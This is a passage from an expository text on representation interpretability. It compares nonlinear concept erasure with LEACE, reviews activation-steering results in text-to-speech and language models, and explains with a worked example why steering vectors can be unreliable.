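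Nonlinear erasers can reduce the leakage that LEACE leaves. In *MANCE*, Avitan and Goldberg (2026) train a classifier to detect the concept and repeatedly move each vector in the direction that makes detection harder. They keep each move within the region where vectors from natural inputs lie, because larger departures could destroy other information. In 119 settings, including 13 language models, adding this procedure to earlier erasers consistently reduced leakage. Avitan and Goldberg acknowledge that erasing one concept can still damage another, because concepts are often correlated. For example, someone who erases profession from biographies has to decide how much information about gender to lose with it.

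### What steering needs

Steering requires a direction that the model responds to and that doesn't change other concepts, applied at the right layer and position. It doesn't require containment, since changing one copy of a concept may be enough. *Decodability Is Not Controllability* (2026) describes attempts to steer a speech generator's output from one voice towards another. At the first layer tested, steering at the positions of the reference recording increased similarity to the target voice by 0.34 more than a random change of the same size. At layer 7, it did no better than random. Where steering worked, it changed the voice but barely affected the word error rate.

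That direction leads from one known voice to another, but a direction for a concept with two values can work across speakers. In *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026), a direction that switches between statement and question intonation worked about as well on a speaker left out of the estimate as on those included. *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026) also reports success with new speakers, but similarity to the original voice fell from 0.84 to 0.76 in the larger of two models. The speaker recogniser used to measure similarity may be sensitive to accent, so the voice may have changed less than this drop suggests.

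Overlapping directions cause side effects. *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) attributes some of the weakness of its combined steering to overlap between emotion and speaker. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, the directions for anger and surprise nearly coincided, and steering towards either one also pushed the speech towards happiness. The steered speech scored only 25% to 31% as high as real angry or surprised speech, and the word error rate was highest for surprise, at 71.5%. Random directions had almost no effect, so the emotion directions did affect the model, but not as their labels suggest.

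Some of these failures can be predicted before steering. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using questions with two possible answers. The steering vector was the average difference between the model's activations for the answer that showed the behaviour and the one that didn't. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual questions pointed the same way, and when the activations for the two kinds of answers were well separated along the vector.

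To see why agreement matters, suppose the difference is (1, 3) for half of the questions and (1, −3) for the other half. The average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 to each. Adding this average moves every answer a little in the intended direction but misses most of what distinguishes the behaviour in either half.

Braun also compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute the vectors. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions for the same behaviour but steered it about equally well. Steering successfully with a direction therefore doesn't show that it is the only direction for its concept, any more than reading the concept accurately from it does.

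Steering can also have an effect that is too small to control what the model writes. When Marinov and colleagues added language directions to Qwen3-4B's vectors, the probabilities of individual words generally shifted towards the intended language, but control over the generated text was limited. Researchers therefore have to test steering on complete outputs and check that the properties that should stay the same do so.
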